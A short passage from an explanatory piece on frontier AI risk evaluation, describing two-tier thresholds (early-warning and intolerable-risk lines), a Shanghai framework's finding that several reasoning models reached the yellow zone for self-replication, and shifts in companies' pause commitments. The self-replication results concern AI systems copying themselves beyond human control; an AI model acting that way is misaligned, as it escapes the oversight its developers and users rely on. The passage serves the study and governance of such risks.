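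Evaluators could also combine an easy test with a strict one, and some frameworks already have two levels. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from a Shanghai group, uses yellow lines for early warnings, which call for tighter controls, and red lines for intolerable risks, which call for suspending development or deployment. In its July 2025 results, several reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication and none was in the red zone. Google DeepMind (2025) had only critical capability levels at first, but added "tracked capability levels" in some areas in April 2026. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint was a similar early marker.

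Passing the easy test could lead to closer monitoring and preparation. Most passes would be false alarms, so this response would have to be cheap. Passing the strict test could justify withholding a model, but that would be expensive, and a company under pressure from competitors might not do it. Anthropic, for example, promised in 2023 to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It now commits to delaying highly capable models only if it has a significant lead or if all its competitors at that level can make a strong case for safety, although it says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.
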